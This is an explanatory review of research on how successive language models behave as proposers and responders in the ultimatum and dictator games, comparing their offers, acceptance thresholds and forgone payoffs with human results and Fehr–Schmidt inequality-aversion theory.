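# How successive language models play the ultimatum game, and what their offers and payoffs show about fairness

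## The ultimatum game and how its payoffs are counted

The ultimatum game is a bargaining experiment in which two players divide a sum of money. The proposer suggests a split, and the responder accepts or rejects it. Each player gets the suggested share if the responder accepts, and both get nothing otherwise. In the classical one-shot game, the proposer makes one offer, the responder answers, and the players have no further contact. Economists and psychologists have run the game with human players for more than forty years, mostly to find out how much people care about fairness when it costs them money.

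More recently, researchers have had large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play both roles. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) reports that six models' average offers ranged from 7.5% to 67.9% of the sum. The offer is the responder's share, so a proposer who offers 7.5% of $100 keeps $92.50 if the responder accepts and gets nothing if the responder refuses. Because the proposer's payoff depends on the responder as well as the offer, it takes some care to interpret.

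### The prediction for self-interested players

Suppose the sum is $100 and offers come in whole dollars. Game theorists solve the game by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first, in this case the responder's. A responder who cares only about money accepts any offer of $1 or more, because rejecting it leaves them with nothing. At $0, they are indifferent between accepting and rejecting.

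If the responder will accept $1, offering a second dollar reduces the proposer's share without making acceptance more likely. So the proposer offers $1 and keeps $99. There is also a second solution, in which the proposer offers $0 and the responder, who is indifferent, accepts. The equilibrium prediction is therefore that the proposer offers the minimum and the responder accepts it.

The reasoning relies on subgame perfection, a stricter standard than Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's plan is the best reply to the other's. Güth and Kocher (2013) point out in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that every possible division of the sum can be an equilibrium in this sense. For example, if a responder plans to reject anything under $60, the proposer's best reply is to offer $60, and the responder never has to carry out the threat. But if the proposer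 offered $20 instead, rejecting it would cost the responder $20, so a purely self-interested responder would accept. Subgame perfection rules out such threats because it requires a plan to be the best choice at every point the game could reach.

The prediction also assumes that both players know the rules, think ahead and care only about their own money, and that the proposer believes all this of the responder. An offer of 40% shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. Even a purely selfish proposer may well offer 40% if they doubt that the responder is selfish.

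### What people offer and reject

*An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first experiment, which used sums between 4 and 10 German marks. Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, give the results for 21 games. The average offer was 37%, and seven proposers suggested an equal split. A week later, with experienced players, the average fell to 32%, only two proposers suggested an equal split, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers. With practice, offers moved slightly closer to the prediction but remained far from it.

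Later experiments mostly found similar results. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40.4% and an average rejection rate of 16.2%. Average offers in individual experiments can be far from the 40.4% average, with 26% in one Peruvian group and 51% in one Japanese group. Offers drop by less than six percentage points between the smallest and largest stakes in the data, measured relative to national income per head, though responders reject less often when more money is at stake.

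Human offers cluster tightly, which the averages don't show. Of the 875 offers that Fehr and Schmidt tallied in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), 71% were between 40% and 50% of the sum and only 3.8% were below 20%. Güth and Kocher describe acceptance as falling quickly towards zero below 20%, while Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, write only that responders often reject such offers. The weaker wording seems safer, because people make so few offers of that size (3.8% of 875 is about 33) that the rejection rate is based on thin data, and the rate also varies from place to place. Among the Machiguenga, a Peruvian group in Falk's table of field experiments, responders refused just one of ten low offers.

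### Why a responder turns money down

A rejection burns money, so a theory of pure self-interest can't account for it. Fehr and Schmidt's answer is inequality aversion: some people dislike unequal outcomes and will pay to avoid them. For two players, one with money x and the other with money y, the first player's satisfaction U is

U = x − a · max(y − x, 0) − b · max(x − y, 0)

The parameter a measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and b measures how much the player dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that players dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead (b ≤ a). They also assume that b lies between 0 and 1, since a player with b = 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead.

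The acceptance threshold, the smallest offer a responder will accept, follows in a few lines. Set the whole sum to 1 and let the offer be s, somewhere below one half. Acceptance gives the responder s and the proposer 1 − s, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2s, and

U = s − a(1 − 2s) = (1 + 2a)s − a

Rejection gives both players nothing, and U = 0. Acceptance is therefore at least as good whenever

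s ≥ a / (1 + 2a)

The threshold is zero when a = 0, as in the self-interested case. It rises to 25% at a = 0.5, 33% at a = 1 and 44% at a = 4, but never reaches 50%, however large a becomes. For example, a responder with a = 0.5 who is offered $20 of $100 would be $60 behind. Accepting would be worth 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10, and rejecting is worth 0, so the responder rejects. At $30 the gap is $40 and accepting is worth 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10, so the responder accepts. In this theory, responders always accept offers of half or more, because they could remove a lead only by rejecting the offer, which would destroy the whole sum.

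Fehr and Schmidt chose values of a to match the ultimatum results, with 30% of people at 0, 30% at 0.5, 30% at 1 and 10% at 4, so the fit to those results is not independent confirmation. For a wider check, Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, collected estimates from 40 articles and found an average a of 0.467, with a 95% interval from 0.302 to 0.642. In the formula, this average gives a threshold of about 24%, with an interval from 19% to 28%, close to where human responders start refusing in large numbers. The 24% does not describe a typical person, because the estimates vary widely and around 40% of them are zero or negative.

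### What an offer earns

A proposer rarely knows the responder's threshold and has to weigh a bigger share against a bigger risk. The proposer's expected payoff, as a fraction of the sum, is

expected payoff = (1 − offer) × chance of acceptance

This is an average over many games, since in any single game the proposer gets either the full remaining share or nothing. The table shows an invented example with $100 at stake. The choosy responder rarely accepts low offers but always accepts an equal split, while the undemanding one accepts any offer.

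| Offer | Chance that the choosy responder accepts | Expected payoff against the choosy responder | Payoff against the undemanding responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | $18 | $90 |
| 30% | 70% | $49 | $70 |
| 40% | 90% | $54 | $60 |
| 50% | 100% | $50 | $50 |

The proposer's best offer is 40% against the choosy responder and the $1 minimum, which leaves $99, against the undemanding one. A proposer who always offers 40% therefore looks skilled with the choosy responder and wasteful with the undemanding one, though its behavior is the same with both. The reverse is true of a proposer who always offers 10%.

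Fehr and Schmidt's four types of responder produce a similar curve. If the proposer offers 25%, 60% of responders accept and the proposer earns $45 on average. An offer of one third is accepted by 90% and earns $60, and an offer of 44% is accepted by everyone and earns about $56. Even a selfish proposer therefore does best by offering a third. Using rejection rates observed in experiments, Güth and Kocher put the most profitable offer higher, at around 40% or an equal split. Human proposers offer roughly what a well-informed money-maximiser would, so it is hard to tell whether they are being generous or prudent.

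Forgone payoff, the share of the best attainable payoff that a player's choice fails to earn, also depends on the responder. Araujo and Uhlig report it for each of their models, which requires assuming a threshold for acceptance. For human responders they assume 25%. The best attainable payoff from $100 is then $75, so a proposer who offers an equal split forgoes a third of it, and one who offers 20% forgoes all of it. Against the choosy responder in the table, a proposer who offers an equal split forgoes only $4 out of $54, or about 7%.

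### Taking away the veto, and adding rounds

Experimenters use the dictator game to separate generosity from fear of rejection. The recipient can't reject the division, so dictators have no need to give as a precaution. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) cites an earlier meta-analysis in which 64% of dictators gave something and the average gift was 28.3% of the sum. This suggests that much of the 40.4% average offer in ultimatum games is generosity and about 12 percentage points are caution, although the two averages come from different sets of experiments.

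The inequality-aversion formula also fails to predict how many people play the dictator game. Because the formula is linear, it predicts that a dictator with b above 0.5 will give exactly half and one with b below 0.5 will give nothing. In one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt discuss, about 60% of dictators gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt concede the failure and suggest a curved version of the formula. This problem with b doesn't affect the responder's threshold, which depends only on a.

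Comparing a language model's offers in the ultimatum and dictator games tests whether it thinks strategically. A proposer has an extra reason to be generous in the ultimatum game because the other player can reject the offer, which isn't possible in the dictator game. Polachek and colleagues therefore argue that a proposer who wants money and thinks strategically should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game.

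Playing the ultimatum game over multiple rounds also changes the balance of power. The players exchange counteroffers up to a fixed limit and get nothing if they never agree. Falk works through a two-round version in which 100 units shrink to 25 if the first offer fails. The original responder makes the second offer and can keep 24 units by offering 1, so the first proposer must offer 25 at the start. If the sum did not shrink, whoever makes the last offer would get 99 units by the same logic. The order of moves and the number of rounds can therefore matter more than anything the players say.

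People follow this logic poorly. When Güth and Tietz let the sum shrink by only a tenth, the second player should have received about 90%, but first offers averaged 30%, and 41% in a second trial. Players also reject an offer and then ask for less money than they just refused. In one large experiment on Falk's list, 81% of rejections were followed by such a request. These choices make some sense if players are comparing shares, but little if they care only about how much money they get.

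### How a language model plays

Comparisons between models need to distinguish family, generation and tier. A family is one developer's line of models, such as OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. A generation is a release step within that line. For example, Polachek and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, which belong to successive generations of one family. A tier is a size or price class within one release, as with GPT-5 mini, the smaller version of GPT-5. Studies often vary more than one of these at once. Araujo and Uhlig tested two of Meta's Llama models, one with 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and one with 70 billion. The small one is Llama 3.2 and the large one is Llama 3.3, so they differ in release as well as size.

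The researcher sends the model a written prompt stating the sum, the role and the rules, and the model replies with a number or with a yes or no. Araujo and Uhlig told the model in the proposer's role that it had a sum, such as $10, to divide between itself and a person or another AI model. In other versions, they asked it to advise a human who had to make the offer. The model had to give a reason, the amount to keep and the amount to give. In the responder's role, it named the lowest share it would accept. Araujo and Uhlig repeated each combination of model, sum and player types 50 times, clearing the context each time so that no reply could draw on an earlier one. They discarded replies in which the two amounts did not add up to the total. This keeps the data consistent, but it also removes some of the arithmetic errors that would cost a model money in a real negotiation.

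In such a design, the researcher collects offers and thresholds separately and calculates what would have happened, so no two models need to play each other. Other studies pair the players, either in cross-play (between different models) or in self-play (between copies of the same model).

A model's replies to the same question vary, so an experiment has to repeat the question. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely next word. Polachek and colleagues left it at each developer's default and put every question to each model 150 times. The repetitions show how consistently a model answers one wording of a question. They aren't equivalent to asking 150 different people, and changing a sentence in the prompt may shift all 150 replies together.

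Clearing the context also makes a game one-shot. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, Guo (2023) instead had the same two players, both run on a version of GPT-4, play five rounds with a fresh $100 each round, and listed the earlier choices and payoffs in each prompt. Proposers cut their offers after an acceptance and raised them after a rejection. A responder in that setting can reject an offer to get better ones later, which is impossible in a one-shot game.

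Two differences in method make the human figures an imperfect benchmark for models. In the experiments that Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled, responders who had to state a threshold in advance, as Araujo and Uhlig's models did, rejected about 13 percentage points more often than responders who answered an actual offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues also left out every experiment with imaginary stakes, whereas a language model offered $40 in a prompt is not actually paid. Real stakes matter for people. In one study that Falk summarises, players gave less in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game when the money was real, but there was no gap when the questions were hypothetical.

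## How much models offer as proposers

Human proposers offer about 40% of the sum on average, and most offer between 40% and 50%. Language models' offers vary much more. A model's offer can also change completely depending on whether it is playing for itself or advising a person, so its average offer is often close to very few of its actual answers.

### Offers by six models

Araujo and Uhlig asked six models to divide $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. At each amount, the model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI model, making sixteen versions of the question. The table gives each model's average offer across all sixteen. The other columns give regression estimates of how much each factor changes the offer, in percentage points, when the others stay the same.

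| Model | Average offer | Each tenfold rise in the sum | Advising a person | Responder is a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | no clear effect | −10.2 | +6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 | no clear effect | −23.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | −4.8 | −12.8 | +27.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −6.0 | −71.6 | no clear effect |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 | no clear effect | +6.6 |
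| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −15.6 | −5.3 | +12.9 |

Gemma is Google's line of small open models. The DeepSeek model is a smaller one that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1, so it may behave differently from R1.

Llama 3.3 70B has the average offer closest to the human one, but its 44.1% is misleading because it mixes two different kinds of answer. When the model plays for itself and has $10 to divide with another AI, its estimated offer in the regression is about 92%. When it advises a person in the same position, the estimate drops to about 20%. The sum and the rules are the same in both prompts, but the second comes from a user who wants help with "an economic problem".

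Even the 20% averages quite different answers. In a more detailed regression, Araujo and Uhlig let the effect of the stakes differ for each pairing of players. As the stakes rise from $10 to $10,000, Llama's advice to a person facing an AI falls from about 7% to close to zero, while its advice to a person facing another person rises from about 1% to about 34%. These are fitted values, and a straight line fits some of the answers badly. One version of the regression puts Llama's offer to another AI at an impossible 101.7% of the sum, which Araujo and Uhlig take to mean that the model gives everything away.

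In the abstract of their revised paper, Araujo and Uhlig write that the very generous offers reflect the risk of rejection. That risk could explain an offer of 60%, but hardly one of 100%, because a proposer who offers everything earns nothing whether or not the responder accepts.

In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, four of the six models offer more to people than to AI models, while Gemma offers people much less. People also offer more to other people, at least in a related game. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), human proposers who faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI offered the first an average of 3.33 points and the second 2.39. AI proposers offered 3.23 and 2.58. The gap showed little sign of changing over ten rounds.

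Araujo and Uhlig also conclude that models generally move towards the equilibrium prediction as the stakes rise. Four of the six do so on average, but the pattern looks less general when each pairing is examined separately. DeepSeek's fitted offer falls from 54% at $10 to 6% at $10,000 when it plays for itself against an AI, but barely changes in the other three pairings. Gemma's offer falls from 50% to 5% in the same pairing, but rises from about zero to 86% when it advises a person facing an AI, which is hard to explain as a bargaining strategy. Human offers change far less as the stakes rise.

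The models are at least consistent when the question stays the same. The stakes and the pairing together explain 94% of the variation in DeepSeek's offers and 89% in Gemma's, but only 29% in GPT-5 mini's and 14% in Mistral's. The number of usable replies varies from 779 for GPT-5 mini to 1,600 for Gemma. Part of this difference may come from the design, since Araujo and Uhlig first asked each question 100 times and later 50. The small Llama model has 1,200 usable replies. If they asked it each question 100 times, a quarter of its replies were incomplete or didn't add up. Its 67.9% average could be somewhat off if those replies came mostly from a few versions of the question.

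### How much of the payoff a model forgoes

No responder answered these offers, so Araujo and Uhlig had to assume a threshold to estimate what they would earn. Set the whole sum to 1, and let s be the offer and t the responder's threshold. The best attainable payoff is 1 − t, from an offer of exactly t. The proposer actually earns 1 − s if s is at least t, and nothing otherwise, which gives:

forgone payoff = (s − t) / (1 − t) when s ≥ t

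forgone payoff = 1 when s < t

GPT-5 mini's average offer of 7.5% is close to the equilibrium prediction, but even an offer that matches the prediction exactly can earn little or nothing if the responder cares about more than money. Against a responder who accepts anything (t = 0), a proposer who offers 7.5% gives up only 7.5% of the best possible payoff, while one who offers an equal split gives up 50%. Against a responder with a threshold of 25%, the 7.5% offer earns nothing, while an equal split gives up only a third of the best possible payoff.

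The formula also counts an offer just below the threshold as a total loss. At a threshold of 25%, a proposer who offers 25% forgoes nothing, but lowering the offer to 24% forgoes everything. The results therefore depend heavily on where Araujo and Uhlig set the threshold.

They assume that every human responder rejects offers below 25%. Real thresholds vary, and this changes the size of the loss. In the mix of responders that Fehr and Schmidt chose to match human experiments, 30% accept any offer. Offering 7.5% of $100 would then earn $27.75 on average, compared with $60 for the best offer, one third of the total. The low offer would forgo 54% of the best payoff instead of 100%, and an equal split would forgo 17% instead of 33%. GPT-5 mini's offers still look poor against people, but they would earn something.

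The human threshold may also depend on who receives the proposer's money. Ozkes and Hanaki (2024) found in *Ultimatum bargaining* that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, but were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. Araujo and Uhlig use the same 25% threshold whether the model plays for itself or advises a person.

For AI responders, the forgone payoff is calculated from the proposing model's own average threshold for the same stakes and pairing, which amounts to self-play. Mistral offers other AIs a little over half the sum on average, yet forgoes only 11% of the payoff, because as a responder it demands nearly half. Against an AI that accepts anything, it would forgo about half the payoff. In the same pairing, GPT-5 mini forgoes only 7.6%, but its offers of about 7% would earn nothing from a responder as demanding as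 Mistral. The measure shows whether a model's offers suit its own threshold, but it isn't much help in predicting how the model would do against other models.

When GPT-5 mini advises people facing an AI, its offers and its own threshold both average a little under 1% of the sum. Most of the offers fall a fraction of a percentage point below the threshold, and the formula counts each of these as a complete loss, so the forgone payoff is 96%. With $100 at stake, almost all of that loss would come from a responder wanting less than a dollar. If the threshold were zero, the forgone payoff from the same offers would be close to zero.

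Araujo and Uhlig find that models generally forgo more when the responder is a person, and suggest that training models to be helpful and polite has made them too generous. Excessive generosity does explain the losses of the small Llama model, which offers people more than 80% when it plays for itself. But other losses come from offering too little. When GPT-5 mini plays for itself, it offers other AIs about 7% and people about 18%, but the assumed threshold rises from almost zero for AIs to 25% for people. Many of its offers to people are therefore too low, and its forgone payoff rises from 7.6% to about 60%. Gemma also offers too little when it advises one person facing another, and forgoes the entire payoff.

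The finding that all six models forgo some payoff is sound in that none of them makes the most profitable offer in every pairing. The exact percentages are much less reliable. The abstract of the revised paper no longer mentions forgone payoff.

### Ten models with a prompt that recommends low offers

Polachek and colleagues took their instructions from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues in villages in Northeast India. Andersen's team wanted to see how people respond to low offers, so they encouraged proposers to make them. They explained in the instructions that a responder who wants as much money as possible should accept any positive amount, and that the lowest offer would then earn the proposer the most. The 458 human proposers offered 19% on average, about half the usual figure. Because the models' instructions came from this experiment, 19% is the fairer comparison for them.

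The sums were 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees, as in the original, plus a fifth sum of 200,000 rupees. In half of the prompts the model already had 493 rupees, and in the other half it had none. Each model played both the ultimatum game and the dictator game, with 150 queries per condition, or 3,000 queries per model.

In the table, the averages for the two games cover the four sums that people also faced. The last column gives the lowest and highest average offer in the ultimatum game across all the sums tested.

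| Player | Dictator game | Ultimatum game | Range across sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 28% | 9–39% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 23% | 17–32% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 34% | 28–37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 45% | 42–50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8% | 2% | 0–6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 38% | 34–45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 37% | 30–40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4% | 20% | 8–37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 2–6% |
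| Kimi K1.5 | 37% | 6% | 0–19% |
| People | not tested | 19% | 12–24% |

Two of the model names that Polachek and colleagues give are doubtful. The identifier they list for GPT-5.1 belongs to GPT-5, and the one they list for Claude Opus 4.1 belongs to Claude Opus 4.5.

Only five of the ten models offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Opus and DeepSeek-R1. At 200,000 rupees, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo offers more in the dictator game. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five models do not understand the strategic difference between the games.

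The wording of the prompts could also explain why GPT-4 gives 49% in the dictator game and 23% in the ultimatum game. Both prompts recommend the lowest offer, but the ultimatum prompt also includes a fairly long argument that a sensible responder would accept it. A model that is strongly influenced by its instructions might offer less in the ultimatum game for that reason alone. A prompt without the recommendation would be a better test, but Polachek and colleagues didn't run one.

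Passing the test is also a poor predictor of how much a model will earn. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1 both pass, with average offers of 4% and 45% respectively. DeepSeek-R1 gives almost nothing when the other player has no veto, and its most common offer in the ultimatum game is one rupee. Many human responders would presumably refuse that, at least when the stakes are small.

Polachek and colleagues contradict themselves about Kimi K1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They list it in one passage among the models that offer significantly more than people, but write in another that it offers less. Their figures support the second statement for every sum except 2,000 rupees. Kimi offers 5% of 20 rupees, 0.5% of 200, 19% of 2,000 and 0.5% of 20,000, while people offer 24%, 17%, 14% and 12% respectively. One column heading in the summary table is also reversed, though the underlying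 averages confirm which five models pass the strategic test.

The same figures show that the stakes explain little. People's average offers fall steadily as the sum grows, although only 24 people made an offer at the highest stake. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers fall steadily, from 5.9% at 20 rupees to zero at 200,000. Polachek and colleagues suggest that this model can take the value of the stakes into account, but I expect much of its apparent sensitivity to come from arithmetic, because its offers are rarely far above the minimum. A model that always offered one rupee would also show a steady fall, since one rupee is 5% of 20 rupees but only 0.5% of 200.

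Other models' offers change erratically with the stake. GPT-3.5 Turbo offers 9% at 20 rupees, 39% at 200 and 10% at 200,000. Opus goes from 37% at 200 rupees to 8% at 2,000. Details that shouldn't matter much can also have large effects. Telling GPT-4 or Kimi that they already had 493 rupees cut their offers by about 15 percentage points, while human proposers' prior earnings made no clear difference. The prompt opened by asking the model to respond as if it were human. When Polachek and colleagues repeated that instruction near the end, Kimi's offers rose by about 30 points and Opus's by about 21.

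### Successive generations within a family

OpenAI's models form the longest sequence in these results. Their average ultimatum offers are 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 23% for GPT-4, 34% for GPT-4o and 45% for GPT-5.1. The oldest and newest models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.1, both offer 14 points more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, so they do equally well by this measure. GPT-4 and GPT-4o fail because they offer 26 and 12 points less.

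Google's two models differ more sharply. Gemini 1.5 Pro offers 2% and fails the strategic test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro offers 38% and passes it. Whether this is an improvement depends on the responder. Gemini 1.5 Pro is closer to the equilibrium prediction and would earn more from a responder who accepts any offer. But if the responder rejects offers below 25%, Gemini 1.5 Pro would earn nothing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would earn only about 17% less than the most it could.

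Comparisons across studies are harder to interpret. GPT-5 mini offers 7.5% on average in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, while the larger model of about the same generation offers 45% in Polachek and colleagues' experiment, despite a prompt that recommends the minimum. The models differ in tier, but the prompts differ too, and only Polachek and colleagues asked for a human-like response. Nobody has run both models on both prompts, so the model's share of the gap is unknown.

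Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, avoided this problem by giving twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the same game with 100 points to divide. Their average offers ranged from 20% to 60%, and only one, Qwen 2.5 14B, came within five percentage points of the human average of 40%.

Seven of the twelve models Bin Tareaf tested belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, which allows a comparison of generations at roughly the same size. The Qwen 1.5 model with 7 billion parameters offers 50%, the Qwen 2.5 model of the same size offers 60%, and the Qwen 3 model with 8 billion offers 22%. Offers don't rise or fall steadily with size either. The Qwen 3 models with 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters all offer about half, unlike the one with 8 billion. Bin Tareaf switched off the Qwen 3 models' optional reasoning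 mode, so their offers might be different with it on.

Offers near one half were already common in 2024. In *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 50 valid replies from each of five leading models available in July 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2. Most of the models typically offered $50 out of $100.

Gemini 1.5 Pro differed, offering between $90 and $99 in many replies. Xie and colleagues call this altruism, although the same model often chose an equal split in the dictator game. Polachek and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro offered only 2% on average. The model may have stated the amount it wanted to keep in Xie and colleagues' earlier experiment, which would make the two results roughly agree. Otherwise, a different prompt or model version changed its offers by around 90 percentage points. In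 either case, a single experiment does not seem to be a good guide to how generous a model is.

### Newer consumer chatbots

*Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) reports the most recent results on one-shot offers. It replicates Araujo and Uhlig's experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini Flash and Gemini Pro. All five offer between 30% and 47% of the pot on average. They offer people 4 to 25 percentage points more than they offer other AIs, and the effect of higher stakes varies by model. None makes the extreme offers that Araujo and Uhlig found.

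Gu suggests that repeated rounds of training on human feedback have moved the models towards human norms. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Araujo and Uhlig ran five of their six models on an ordinary notebook computer, while Gu tested commercial chatbots, so the models differed in size and type of product as well as date. Xie and colleagues also found equal splits in 2024, which makes it doubtful that the leading chatbots had to change much to match human norms.

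Gu reports that the five chatbots forgo between 25% and 63% of the attainable payoff. If the calculation is the same as Araujo and Uhlig's, some of these losses must come from offers that are too low. When a responder with threshold t accepts an offer of s, the proposer forgoes (s − t) / (1 − t) of the attainable payoff, which is at most s. A chatbot that offers no more than 47% on average can therefore forgo 63% only if some of its offers fall below the assumed threshold. Even a proposer whose average offer is close to the human one can be rejected if individual offers are below what the responder will accept.

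Gu also reports 6,832 proposer replies, which is puzzling because five chatbots, four pairings, four sums and ten repetitions should give 800. Gu's abstract names products without their versions, so the results are hard to place in a sequence of generations. The newest model that the other one-shot studies identify by version is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

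## When models accept or reject as responders

Models differ widely in the offers they accept, even though a responder's decision looks simpler than a proposer's because accepting brings money and rejecting brings nothing. Some accept 1% of the sum, and others reject anything less than half.

Researchers measure how a model responds to offers by either asking for its acceptance threshold or showing it a series of offers and counting how many it accepts. Asking is quicker, but it is only reliable if the model would act on the number it gives. Showing offers also reveals models that have no threshold, such as one that rejects at random.

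### Early models imitating people

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) ran one of the earliest tests, in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, on five OpenAI models that predate ChatGPT. Each prompt was a short story in which, for example, Mr. Wagner receives $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4. The story stopped just before Ms. Huang's decision, and they recorded how likely the model was to continue with "accept" or "reject". They tested every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10, with 10,000 pairs of names.

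The largest model's answers followed the human pattern. It almost always predicted acceptance of $5 or more and rarely predicted acceptance of $0 or $1. The smaller models predicted acceptance at about the same rate whatever the offer, so their answers are not evidence of selfishness or generosity.

The models predicted what a named person would do, so the results show that a large model could reproduce the human pattern in 2022, but not what it would accept when playing for itself. The predictions also depended heavily on gender. The largest model gave a man a 60% chance of accepting $2 from a woman, but gave a woman only a 20% chance of accepting $2 from a man. The training text probably included descriptions of the ultimatum game, too. Aher and colleagues wrote new versions of their other three experiments to guard against this, but used the standard ultimatum game.

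### Thresholds that models state

Araujo and Uhlig asked each of their six models for the lowest share it would accept, or that the user should accept, using the same sums and pairings as for offers. The table lists the average thresholds next to the average offers from the previous section.

| Model | Average threshold | Average offer as proposer | Usable threshold replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 7.5% | 795 |
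| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 44.1% | 1,400 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | 23.2% | 1,400 |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 16.5% | 33.1% | 710 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% | 67.9% | 597 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | 62.3% | 1,365 |

Every model offers more on average than it demands. Four of the six also demand less than the 25% that Araujo and Uhlig assume for people. The real gap may be larger, because people who state a threshold in advance tend to reject more often than people who answer an actual offer.

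As with offers, some of the averages combine very different answers. The small Llama model demands half the sum in three of the four pairings, but only about 9% when it plays for itself against another AI. The large Llama model demands about 3% in those same three pairings, but when it plays for itself against another AI, its fitted threshold rises from 2% when the sum is $10 to 53% when it is $10,000. Mistral demands about half in every pairing, though its individual answers typically differ from its average by around 17 percentage points. Only GPT-5 mini is consistently close to the equilibrium prediction, with thresholds below 1% in all four pairings.

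Araujo and Uhlig's regressions also have no separate estimate for DeepSeek when it advises one person facing another, so its 16.5% average threshold seems to come from only three of the four pairings. The overall figure would fall to about 12% if the average threshold in the fourth pairing were zero, and rise to about 25%, the same as the assumed human threshold, if it were half the sum. DeepSeek could therefore be either much less demanding than people or about as demanding.

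Uneven numbers of replies also distort the averages. More of DeepSeek's replies are to small sums, where its threshold is higher, and the fitted trend suggests that weighting the four sums equally would lower its average to about 14%. Games between two AIs seem to make up about a third of the small Llama model's replies instead of a quarter, and weighting the pairings equally would raise its average from 36% to about 40%. The averages for GPT-5 mini and Mistral, at the two ends of the range, are more reliable because their data cover every pairing and their thresholds barely change from one pairing to another.

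### Giving half and accepting a dollar

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, asked four models, 100 times each, for the smallest part of $100 they would accept. GPT-4o answered $1 every time. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also set lower thresholds than people did, but DeepSeek-V3 did not.

GPT-4o also gave away exactly $50 every time in the dictator game. The combination is odd if both answers come from a single view of fairness. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player who gives away half must have a b of at least 0.5, a strong dislike of being ahead. A player who accepts $1 of $100 must have an a of about 0.01 or less, almost no dislike of being behind. Fehr and Schmidt assume the opposite for people, that they dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead.

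Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, found the same reversal in Gemma 7B, an older Google model. Gemma accepted any positive offer but offered an average of 46% to 48% when the prompt gave the players a gender. They estimate a at 0.454 and b at 0.542.

Their estimate of a is probably much too high. Rearranging the formula for the threshold s gives

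a = s / (1 − 2s)

Offers were in whole units, out of sums of 2 to 10 units. The smallest positive offer was therefore 25% of a sum of 4, which corresponds to an a of 0.5, and 10% of a sum of 10, which corresponds to 0.125. These values are only upper limits on a, because the model never had the chance to accept a smaller positive share. A responder who accepts every positive offer could also have an a of zero. An a of 0.454 implies a threshold of about 24%, almost the same as the human average in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis. The estimate therefore makes the model look like a typical person, although it never rejected a positive offer.

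Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025), in *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, showed models actual offers instead of asking for the lowest offer they would accept. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins out of 100, whereas people's acceptance rate rose gradually with the offer. The offers came from an earlier experiment with people, who seldom offer less than 20%, so there is less evidence on how the models treat very low offers.

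Whether these thresholds count as human-like depends on the test. Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew one answer from a model and one from a person, and checked which was more typical of people. GPT-4o passed this test in every game, including as a responder. But the test compares single answers, so a model can pass by always giving one answer that is common among people, such as $1, even though one hundred people would be very unlikely to all give that answer.

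### How easily thresholds change

Wang and colleagues also gave the models fourteen different personas, such as a gender, an age group or an occupation. The personas changed the responder's threshold in 52% of the comparisons, a higher share than for any other decision tested. In the public goods game, where players choose how much to contribute to a shared pool, personas changed the contribution in only 12.5%.

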